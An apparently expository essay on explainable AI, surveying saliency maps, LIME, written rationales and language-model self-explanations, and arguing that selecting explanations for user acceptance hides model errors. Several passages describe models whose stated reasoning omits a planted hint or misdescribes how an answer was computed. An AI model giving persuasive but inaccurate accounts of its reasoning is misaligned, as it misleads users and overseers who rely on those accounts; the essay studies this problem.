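# Why explanations that persuade users can hide a model's errors

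## What model explanations are and the two jobs they are given

In machine learning, an explanation is any text, picture or score meant to tell a person why a model gave its output. People want explanations because most modern models don't give readable reasons for their outputs. When a hospital system marks an X-ray as pneumonia or a bank's model turns down a loan, the doctor or applicant sees only the decision and perhaps a percentage. Researchers have spent more than a decade developing methods to explain such outputs, in a field called explainable AI (XAI).

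### What a model learns, and why nobody can simply read it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs by kind of animal or e-mails into spam and non-spam. Engineers train it rather than writing its rules by hand. They collect examples, each with the right answer attached (the label), and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting relationship between inputs and outputs a decision rule. Training can produce any rule that gets the labels right, and the procedure has no way to distinguish the rule the engineers intended from the others.

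A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is trained in a similar way on text. It learns to continue a passage and produces its answers one word at a time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes. The developers have all of these numbers but cannot read the model's reasons from them. By the strict test in Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a model is transparent if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time, which no one could do with billions of calculations. In March 2025 Anthropic traced some of the pathways inside one Claude model, but the tracing took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen words, and it captured only a fraction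 of the computation.

This matters mainly because models often learn a shortcut instead of the rule their makers wanted. A shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. If nearly every training photograph of a cow has grass in it, a model can score well on cows by detecting grass, and Geirhos and colleagues cite classifiers that fail when the cow stands on a beach. They also trained a small network, as a toy example, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned to use position rather than shape, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing once the shapes moved.

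In a more realistic medical case they describe, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it had not seen. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could guess fairly well from that because some hospitals have more pneumonia patients than others.

The usual way to check a classifier is to test it on data held back from training, but this does little to reveal shortcuts, because the held-back data contains them too. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to separate online newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It got 94% of the held-back messages right, but much of that accuracy came from words such as "Posting", which is part of the message header. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training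 messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On a new collection of web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would score 50%, the classifier scored 57.3%. A second version, trained after someone had removed many of the useless words, scored lower on the held-back messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by the held-back test would have selected the version that did worse on the web pages.

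### What an explanation looks like

Many explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after the model has been trained. Lipton notes that this lets the model keep all its accuracy, since nobody has to simplify it. But the explanation then comes from a different process than the output does. Lipton points out that people may also decide by one process and explain their decisions by another.

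For images, the standard form is the saliency map, a picture marking the parts of the input that a method scores as important to the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed one as follows. A classifier gives an image I a score S(I) for a category such as "dog". Near one particular photograph, a straight-line formula approximates that score,

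S(I) ≈ w·I + b,

where w is the derivative of the score with respect to the pixels, so it contains one number for each colour value in the photograph. A large number, positive or negative, means that a small change there would move the "dog" score a lot. The map gives each pixel the largest absolute value among its colour channels. One expects the bright pixels to fall on the dog. Whether they do depends on the classifier, and also on the method.

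Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a different method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), that needs no access to the model's internals. LIME divides the photograph into patches, greys out random selections of them, and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those records, counting the versions closest to the original most heavily, and displays the few patches with the largest weights. In one demonstration, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" as its top answer for a picture with an acoustic guitar. The patches LIME displayed for that answer showed the fretboard.

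An explanation of a text model's output can be a rationale, meaning words offered as the reason for that output. Some rationales are highlights, which are words selected from the input. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) used beer reviews whose writers also gave star ratings for aspects such as look and smell. One part of the system selects a few words from the review, and another predicts the rating from those words alone. For a five-star rating for look, the system selected "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The two parts learn together, so the highlight is part of how the system makes its prediction rather than a post hoc explanation.

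Other rationales are newly written sentences. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) uses a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. In one example, an adult in black holds a stick in the first sentence and walks away empty-handed in the second. A crowd worker explained the contradiction: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Camburu and colleagues trained models to write such explanations. The dataset has shortcuts, since words like "nobody" appear mostly in contradictions. A model that saw only the second sentence got 66 of 100 labels right, but it wrote only about 7 correct explanations for the same hundred examples. At least for that generation of models, then, correct explanations were much harder to produce from shortcuts than correct labels.

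Current language models write fluent reasons for almost anything. A self-explanation is a rationale that a language model writes for its own answer, and the term also covers the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. In an example from Anthropic, Claude internally adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and another working out the last digit. When a user asks how it got 95, Claude writes that it carried the 1, which is the textbook method. The answer is right, but the explanation doesn't describe how Claude computed it.

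Self-explanations do contain real information about a model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on questions such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease. Five other models then predicted what the tested model would answer about a slightly different patient, both with and without its explanation. Depending on the tested model, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. But in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, also depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The wording of an explanation gives readers little help in telling the accurate information from the misleading. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes self-explanations as highly plausible but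 "questionably faithful", meaning that they convince people but are of doubtful accuracy about the model.

### Accepting an output and approving a model

People come to an explanation with different tasks, and Ribeiro and colleagues already separated trusting a prediction from trusting a model.

Suppose a model predicts that a doctor's patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor knows medicine, can examine the patient, and has to decide now whether to accept the prediction. For the doctor, an explanation succeeds if it leads them to accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones.

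*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a trained model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. A hospital is about to start using the model. She doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image. She has to say whether the model is fit for use, not assess a single patient, and an explanation succeeds if it leads her to the tag.

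The same explanation can help with one task and hinder the other. Suppose the model says "arthritis", the patient does have arthritis, and the explanation highlights the tag. A doctor who rejects the output because of that explanation has rejected a right answer. The engineer, however, has learned that the model relies on the tag, a flaw she would have missed if she had looked only at accuracy, because this case would raise the model's score.

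In practice, engineers were long the main audience for explanations. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations and found that those who used explanations mostly did so to debug and audit models before release. Few showed them to the people affected by a decision. Since then, chatbots have begun giving written reasons for their answers to anyone who asks. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds managers, who need explanations to build trust, and notes that the needs of these groups can conflict. Doctors and engineers want to find out whether trust is deserved, while someone who has to get a product into use may simply want more of it.

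### The husky and the wolf

The best-known demonstration that an explanation can expose a faulty model comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier. They hand-picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple statistical model on them, using image features from Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

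The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanations. The classifier had labeled eight correctly, but had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students then said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Next they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which for the misclassified husky showed patches of snow, and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the answers independently, and their majority vote determined whether each student had named snow or the background as something the classifier might be using.

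| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These shifts are large and in the direction an engineer would hope for. The explanation lowered trust because it looked wrong to people who know that snow is not part of a wolf. Since 25 students named the snow and 3 still trusted the model, at least one student must have done both, so noticing the flaw did not always lead students to distrust the model.

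The husky study has several limits. Ribeiro and colleagues planted the fault themselves and chose the ten images, including the two mistakes that revealed the shortcut, and they acknowledge that the sample was small. Snow is also a very visible shortcut. In a later study by Adebayo and colleagues, people who were given explanations but not told what to look for failed to find the model's shortcut. The husky study also had no sound classifier for comparison, so it can't show whether the students would have kept trusting a model that deserved it. The students answered twice about the same pictures, so some of the change may come from taking a second look. The study still supports a narrower but useful conclusion, that when a shortcut is visible and the explanation marks it, people with some training can recognise it and mostly withdraw their trust.

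In the same paper's guitar example, by contrast, the network's top answer was wrong, but Ribeiro and colleagues write that the explanation "enhances trust in the classifier" because a fretboard is a reasonable feature to rely on. That may be fair as a judgement of the network in general, but the explanation also makes it easier for someone deciding whether the picture shows an electric guitar to accept the wrong answer.

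Whoever chooses which explanations people see often judges them by how they look. In the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues, many organisations considered it key to success that a model's explanations stay close to an expert's intuition, and some had experts vet explanations before users saw them. Lipton had warned in 2016 that tuning explanations to satisfy subjective demands might, deliberately or not, produce "misleading but plausible explanations". Suppose the students in the husky study had voted between two explanation methods, one marking the snow and the other marking the ears and muzzle. The second would have had a good chance of winning, since people tell a wolf from a dog by the ears and muzzle. If it won, the ten students who trusted the classifier would have had no reason to stop.

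## Convincing, faithful and error-revealing explanations

Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person. Someone who prefers a picture marking a wolf's ears and muzzle to one marking snow is judging plausibility. People easily confuse it with three other qualities. Persuasiveness is how much an explanation raises the chance that a person accepts the output. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what caused the output. Error exposure is how much the explanation helps a person tell a wrong output from a right one, or a faulty model from a sound one.

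In the husky study, the snow patches in the explanation looked unreasonable and lowered trust. They also matched what the classifier used and revealed its fault. These qualities don't always occur together.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguished two strategies for producing explanations. A descriptive strategy matches the model as closely as the chosen format allows, while a persuasive strategy accepts a looser match to suit the user's knowledge, preferences or expectations. Herman's example of a format is the decision tree, a chart of questions that branch towards an answer. A tree 40 levels deep may imitate a model well but be too large for anyone to understand, so a researcher cuts off everything below the tenth level. Herman counts this as persuasive, even though the researcher only wants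 people to understand the tree.

Herman also gave a formula for the pull towards the user. Suppose the explanation is itself a small model, which a researcher fits by making its squared error against the real model as small as possible. Herman's proposal adds a penalty for disagreeing with the user,

C · Σ (y_user(x) − y_expl(x))²,

where y_user(x) is what the user expects for input x, y_expl(x) is what the explanation predicts, and C, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. With C at 0, the explanation simply imitates the model. With C at 1, and an explanation flexible enough to give any value, the best compromise lies halfway between the model and the user. If the model gives a picture a wolf score of 0.9 and the user expects 0.1, the explanation gives 0.5, which describes neither of them. Herman wanted this trade-off out in the open, where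 researchers could control it, and asked when it becomes unethical to manipulate an explanation in order to persuade.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) apply a similar distinction to the explanations themselves. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Unlike Herman's persuasive strategies, which give up some accuracy by definition, a plausible explanation can also be faithful, and an explanation can also be neither. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It learns to write what a person would write, but its training doesn't tie its sentences to the computation they are meant to explain.

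Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with recidivism prediction, where a model estimates whether a defendant will offend again. A judge sees the prediction with an explanation and believes it reflects the model's reasoning. Suppose the explanation cites earlier convictions, but the model relied on the defendant's postcode. Neither the judge nor the defence would have reason to object. Because the explanation has legal consequences, Jacovi and Goldberg write that a plausible but unfaithful one "may be the worst-case scenario".

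Asking the judge to rate the explanation would not uncover the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they reject using human-written explanations to test faithfulness, because this rewards a model's explanation for resembling what a person would have said. Researchers have to test the model itself, for instance by deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the output changes. Such tests are indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information.

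Plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which a layperson may find convincing while a doctor notices its flawed reasoning. Sometimes plausibility is all the reader needs. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks a language model what 5! equals. The model may have memorised the answer, but the useful explanation is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, because the student wants to learn about factorials, not about the model.

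Many researchers use "plausibility" and "persuasiveness" to mean the same thing. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition uses the word "convincing", which could cover either, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still lists the two as alternative names. But researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people for ratings or by comparing an explanation with a human one. To measure persuasiveness, they have to compare how people act on the output with and without the explanation.

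People's stated confidence in a model can differ from how much they rely on it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see a simple two-feature formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than participants who used an eight-feature model without seeing its workings, a difference of 0.25 on a five-point scale. Yet their estimates were no closer to the model's than the other group's were. The difference in confidence was small and did not reappear when the researchers repeated the experiment with other prices, so it is weak evidence about confidence, but it does show why confidence ratings can't replace measurements of what people decide.

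### Wrong outputs and bad reasons

"Error" here also covers both wrong outputs and right outputs given for bad reasons, as when the arthritis model relied on a hospital tag.

Agarwal and colleagues imagine a language model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy from medical records. Its explanation cites white blood cell count and serotonin level, but the prediction depends on something irrelevant, such as the number of days since the patient's last visit. A physician who finds the explanation medically sensible accepts the prediction. The prediction will be right by chance for some patients, but the model is still faulty.

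Conversely, a model that relies on the proper medical measurements will still get some unusual patients wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that an explanation can faithfully reflect the reasoning behind an incorrect prediction. The physician should reject that prediction, but an engineer would have no reason to withdraw the model because of it. Evaluations therefore need to measure separately how well explanations expose wrong outputs and how well they expose flawed models.

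### Measuring error exposure for outputs

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, treat faithfulness as something a researcher can calculate from the model and the explanation, and keep it apart from how well the explanation helps someone do a task. Error exposure belongs with the task. For single outputs, two rates are enough to define it:

- a is the chance that a person accepts an output that is right.
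- b is the chance that a person accepts an output that is wrong.

The difference a − b measures discrimination, the person's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. It is zero for someone who accepts everything (a = b = 1) and for someone who rejects everything (a = b = 0). An explanation exposes errors to the extent that it raises a − b above its value without the explanation. It persuades to the extent that it raises overall acceptance, which it can do by raising b.

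A made-up example shows how much convincing explanations can differ from error-revealing ones. A model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. People see the answers alone, with convincing explanations, or with error-revealing ones.

| | a | b | a − b | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 8 | 24 | 68 |
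| Convincing explanation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 14 | 8 | 78 |
| Revealing explanation | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 | 24 | 74 |

The convincing explanation produces the most correct decisions, even though it makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because it gets them to agree more often with a model that is usually right. It would rank first in a study that reported only the number of correct decisions. Whether it is the best choice depends on how much harm each mistake does, because people who see it accept 14 wrong answers, compared with 2 for the revealing explanation. With yes-or-no questions, rejecting a wrong answer also gives people the right one. When there are many possible answers, people may reject the wrong one and still not find the right one, so researchers need to count error recovery separately.

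Signal detection theory, a framework for studying how well people tell a real signal from noise, makes the same distinction. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses it to separate sensitivity, which is how well a person detects errors, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence. In these terms, an explanation can change how readily people report errors without improving their ability to detect them.

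Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this approach to more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. They call a the hit rate and b the false alarm rate. When a person's first judgement disagreed with the AI's, the person switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where the AI was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, so a − b was only 14 percentage points in the cases where advice could make a difference. People mostly kept their own answer whether the advice was good or bad, so they were not especially gullible. In conditions where the AI explained its advice, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern of better discrimination between right and wrong advice.

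### Measuring error exposure for models

An engineer deciding whether to approve a model needs to know how much an explanation should change her estimate of the probability that the model is faulty. She can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

Suppose that one animal classifier in five relies on a shortcut in the background. The engineer applies an explanation method to a new classifier and looks at whether it highlights the animal or the background. Method 1 highlights the animal for 90% of sound models and 85% of faulty ones. If it highlights the animal, the chance that the model is faulty is

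P(faulty | animal) = P(animal | faulty) · P(faulty) / [P(animal | faulty) · P(faulty) + P(animal | sound) · P(sound)]

= (0.85 × 0.2) / (0.85 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.19.

Suppose there are 100 models, 80 of them sound and 20 faulty. Method 1 highlights the animal for 72 of the sound models and 17 of the faulty ones. So 89 models get a reassuring picture, and 17 of those, or about 19%, are faulty. Seeing such a picture therefore lowers the engineer's estimate of the chance that a model is faulty only slightly, from 20% to about 19%.

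Method 2 also highlights the animal for 90% of sound models, but for only 30% of faulty ones. This reassuring result appears for 72 sound and 6 faulty models, so it lowers the chance of a fault to 6 in 78, about 8%. The method highlights the background for 8 sound and 14 faulty models, so a highlighted background raises the chance to 14 in 22, about 64%.

| Chance that the model is faulty | Method 1 | Method 2 |
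|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 20% | 20% |
| After a highlighted animal | 19% | 8% |
| After a highlighted background | 27% | 64% |

How well a method reveals errors depends on how differently it behaves for faulty and sound models. Method 2 is seven times as likely to highlight the background for a faulty model as for a sound one (70% against 10%), while Method 1 is only one and a half times as likely (15% against 10%).

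Suppose a panel compares the methods by how sensible their pictures look. Method 1 highlights the animal for 89 of the 100 models and Method 2 for 78, so Method 1 wins. But the two methods treat sound models identically, so all 11 of Method 1's extra sensible-looking pictures come from faulty models.

These percentages are invented. To estimate the real ones, someone has to run the method on a collection of models whose faults are already known, because a single model's pictures are not enough. The calculation also assumes that the engineer recognises a highlighted background as a warning, which is easy with snow but much harder with a shortcut she has never thought of.

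### When faithfulness and error exposure come apart

Neither measure includes faithfulness, which may be unnecessary if an accurate account of a faulty computation also shows the fault. The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues are a good test of whether it does, because some participants saw an explanation that was as faithful as possible.

The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some participants saw those numbers, including $350,000 for every bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The explanation was faithful because the model computed its prices from exactly those numbers. Participants saw ten ordinary New York City apartments, then two odd ones. The researchers had made up the last one, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because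 it added the same amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

Participants who could see the numbers corrected this price less than those who could not. The result held when 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to typical American levels. This apartment was invented, so nobody could know its true value. The other unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had really been sold, and the final estimates of participants who saw the numbers were further from its sale price.

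Participants who saw the two-feature formula were better than the others at predicting the model's output, so they did not miss its mistake because they misunderstood the model. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd apartment itself. In a later experiment they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the gap between the groups essentially disappeared. The note added no information about the model but drew attention to where it was likely to fail. The participants were online workers, and an estate agent might have noticed the third bathroom unaided, but these participants failed to correct the mistake even with a fully faithful explanation.

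An explanation can also be accurate in what it says but leave out the shortcut the model used. Researchers often test a language model's written reasoning by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C without mentioning the professor, they usually count the reasoning as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three small language models and found that the reasoning failed it for at least 80% of the switched answers.

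They then replaced all the written reasoning in the failed cases with an ellipsis. In many settings more than a fifth of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did. In those cases, the reasoning had helped to produce the original answer even though it omitted the hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue that much of this reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any readable text has to compress what the model computes. As further evidence, they had the models answer the same question repeatedly. When the hint was the professor's remark, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata, more attempts made little difference for any of the three.

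The person using the model normally reads only one attempt. For that reader, the hint acts as a shortcut, because it changes the answer but has no bearing on the question. The explanation gives plausible steps towards C and doesn't mention the professor. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly argues that written reasoning can set out a valid path to the solution and still omit critical factors that affected the answer.

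We could reasonably require a faithful explanation to mention everything that mattered. Reasoning that omits the hint would then be unfaithful, which would remove this counterexample. But the requirement would also exclude nearly every explanation short enough to read, and it wouldn't affect the apartment experiments, where the formula left nothing out.

Unfaithful explanations, on the other hand, can reveal errors. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights words in a text as its explanation. When the model's output is right, the system highlights random content words. When the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output, yet users quickly do better, because they trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the commas. Jacovi and Goldberg offer this as a warning to researchers who take better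 decisions as proof of faithfulness. It works equally well as proof that error exposure doesn't require faithfulness. (They don't say how a system could know when to highlight the commas, and a system that knew could simply warn the user.)

Ye and Durrett (2022) found something similar with real language models in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*. They gave InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 250 small puzzles. A puzzle listed facts such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", then asked who hangs out with a student. In one version the model answered before explaining, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. Even so, explanations that misstated the facts came mostly with wrong answers. In 89.6% of the puzzles, either the explanation was factual and the answer was right, or the explanation was not factual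 and the answer was wrong.

Their percentages let us calculate a and b for two imaginary readers. The first accepts an answer only if its explanation gets the listed facts right. This reader accepts 120 of the 137 right answers and 9 of the 113 wrong ones, so a is about 0.88 and b about 0.08. The second accepts an answer if the explanation supports it. Almost all the explanations do, so this reader accepts 134 right answers and 104 wrong ones, and a is about 0.98 and b about 0.92. With the same explanations, discrimination is 0.80 for the first reader and 0.06 for the second.

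The first reader succeeded largely because the puzzles include the facts needed to check the explanations. On harder questions drawn from encyclopedia text, the match fell to 77.6%. InstructGPT is also long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models' explanations reveal errors in this way. The order of answer and explanation doesn't prove that the explanation was unfaithful either. The model may have misread the facts once and repeated the misreading in both places, in which case the explanation partly reflected the cause of the error. The invented highlights are the clearer counterexample, but the puzzles show that a false statement in an explanation can be a useful warning whether or not it reflects the model's computation.

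So faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for exposing errors. Whether an unfaithful explanation is safe to act on depends on the action, though Herrewijnen and colleagues insist that it never is. A user who only has to accept or reject an answer can do well with Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted commas, as long as they keep appearing with wrong answers. An engineer who wants to repair the model needs to know what caused those answers. If she believed the highlights and removed punctuation from the training data, she would have no reason to expect fewer mistakes.

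## The argument that seeking acceptance hides errors

A convincing explanation can fail to expose errors, but that alone doesn't mean that most convincing explanations will. For that to happen, something has to keep favouring the convincing explanations over the revealing ones. The argument that this does happen has four premises:

1. People judge an explanation largely by how well it fits what they expect, because they cannot see the model's real reasons.
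2. How an explanation looks can vary independently of those reasons.
3. Content that reveals an error usually lowers acceptance.
4. Training, researchers' choice of methods and companies' product aims tend to favour explanations that win acceptance.

So the explanations that people end up seeing will tend to reveal fewer errors.

This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives an invented example. One part of a system highlights words in a film review, and a second part uses only those words to decide whether the review is positive. The developers trained the first part to imitate highlights made by people. The system wrongly classifies the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short" as negative because of the word "Iran", and replacing that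 word with "Hawaii" would change the answer. But people avoid giving a country's name as a reason for disliking a film, so the system has learned to highlight "disappointed". The reader sees what looks like a simple misreading of one word and has no reason to suspect a bias against films about Iran.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that plausibility is best understood as an incentive of whoever supplies the explanation. The supplier may gain from persuading people that an output is right, while the reader wants to understand how the model reached it.

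The premises need different kinds of support. Premise 1 is an empirical claim about people, and readers who can't see the computation could go by the model's track record instead of their expectations. A few examples are enough to support premise 2, such as Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 when it had added the numbers another way. Premise 3 is almost true by definition for a single wrong output, since a reader who notices the error is less likely to accept the output. Whether explanations that reveal errors lower acceptance overall is an empirical question, because they may also make people more willing to accept correct outputs. Premise 4 is an empirical claim about institutions and won't hold everywhere. A company that sells debugging tools, for instance, has good reason to choose explanations that reveal bugs.

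### The feeling of understanding

Psychologists have found that people often don't notice when an explanation has taught them little, which makes judging explanations by expectation more harmful. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original experiments, by Rozenblit and Keil. Participants rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as a zipper or a can opener, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Afterward, they rated their understanding lower.

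Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found it was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures. Other researchers have since found it in children, in experts and in people's views on public policy. The traditional explanation is that people recognise the general pattern of how something works and mistake this for knowing the details. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they may replace the hard question of how a device works with an easier one, such as whether they can operate it. Someone reading an explanation of a loan decision could similarly ask whether it sounds like something a lender would consider, rather than how this particular model works.

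In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested for the illusion with a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. Participants played private lenders viewing a table of 16 loan requests. The explanations came from SHAP, a widely used method that gives each feature a number for how far it moved the prediction from the average. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

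The 107 online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 before they saw any explanations and 4.75 afterwards. They then answered eight questions about what the model would predict for other applicants and got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Taking the test hardly changed their ratings, but after they saw their results the average fell to 3.64, lower than before the explanations. Another 40 participants, supervised by a moderator, also lowered their ratings after seeing their results.

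The study had no comparison group that took the test without explanations, so it can't show how much people learned from the explanations. It does show that people felt they understood more than they did, and mostly found out only when someone showed them the right answers. This supports premise 1 only indirectly, because the experiment didn't vary how well the explanations matched people's expectations.

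*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that the illusion affects scientific researchers too. If it does, developers of explanation methods can't rely on their own sense of having understood a model when they choose between methods.

### How publication selects for what users like

In 2017, Herman described how a research field could drift towards convincing explanations. Researchers often design a method to produce simple explanations, then evaluate it by how much people trust or understand the results. People trust and understand a model more when it matches their expectations, so a method whose explanations lean towards those expectations can score higher even if it describes the model less accurately. Papers with the best scores get published, and other researchers build on their methods. After several rounds, the field's methods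 may fit users' preferences without anyone intending it.

The drift is most harmful when users have a wrong idea of the model. Herman argues that, past some point, explanations score higher in the evaluation for resembling that wrong idea. Machine translation researchers also rely on human judgement, but this bias is less of a problem for them because they aim to match what a human would produce. An explanation is supposed to describe a model, which may work quite differently from a human.

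Herman's position paper presents no data. Its central claim is that if people's expectations predict their trust and understanding, then choosing explanation methods through user studies will build those expectations into the methods. The same thing could happen faster in a company that compares two versions of a product and keeps the one whose answers users accept more often, or in training that rewards a model for human approval.

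### The arithmetic of acceptance

The conflict between the two aims can be written as a pair of formulas. Let q be the share of the model's outputs that are right. As before, a and b are the chances that a person accepts a right output and a wrong one. Then

acceptance = qa + (1 − q)b

correct decisions = qa + (1 − q)(1 − b).

The second formula assumes yes-or-no questions. Both formulas contain qa, so anyone trying to raise either total has a reason to help people accept right outputs. The formulas differ only in how they treat wrong outputs. Raising b by one percentage point adds (1 − q) percentage points to acceptance and subtracts the same amount from correct decisions.

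In a hypothetical example, a model gets 80 of 100 cases right, and there are two methods of explaining its outputs. With Explanation A, people accept 95% of the right outputs and 80% of the wrong ones. With Explanation B, they accept 85% of the right outputs and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 16 | 6 |
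| Total acceptances | 92 | 74 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 82 |

People accept 18 more outputs with A than with B, but with B they make two more correct decisions and accept ten fewer errors. With a perfect explanation, they would accept all 80 right outputs and reject every wrong one, which is 12 fewer acceptances than with A. Whenever people accept more outputs than the model gets right, some of the accepted outputs must be wrong.

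Acceptance is also much easier to measure. A company can count how often users accept an output without knowing which outputs were right. The difference in acceptance is also large enough for a small test to detect. If decisions are independent, about 33 decisions per explanation would be enough for the expected difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. Reaching that threshold for the difference in correct decisions would take about 3,000 per explanation.

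Small advantages also build up when researchers copy one another, as in Herman's account. Suppose A and B start out equally common, and each year researchers adopt them in proportion to the acceptance they get. After ten years, A would make up about 90% of the explanations in use. If researchers selected for correct decisions instead, the method would work, but slowly, with B reaching only about 56% in the same period.

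The result in this example depends on the model's accuracy. When the model is right more than about 83% of the time, A also produces more correct decisions, like the convincing explanation in the earlier example. At 90% accuracy, A gives about 88 correct decisions in 100 and B about 84. Users still accept 8 wrong outputs with A, compared with 3 with B, so B would be the better choice if accepting a wrong output did more than 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This is plausible in medicine but less so for film recommendations. As models improve, counting correct decisions will favour explanations like A more often.

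### Learning from feedback

If users repeatedly find that a model's sensible-looking explanations support wrong answers, they should learn to stop relying on how the explanations look. This would weaken premise 1.

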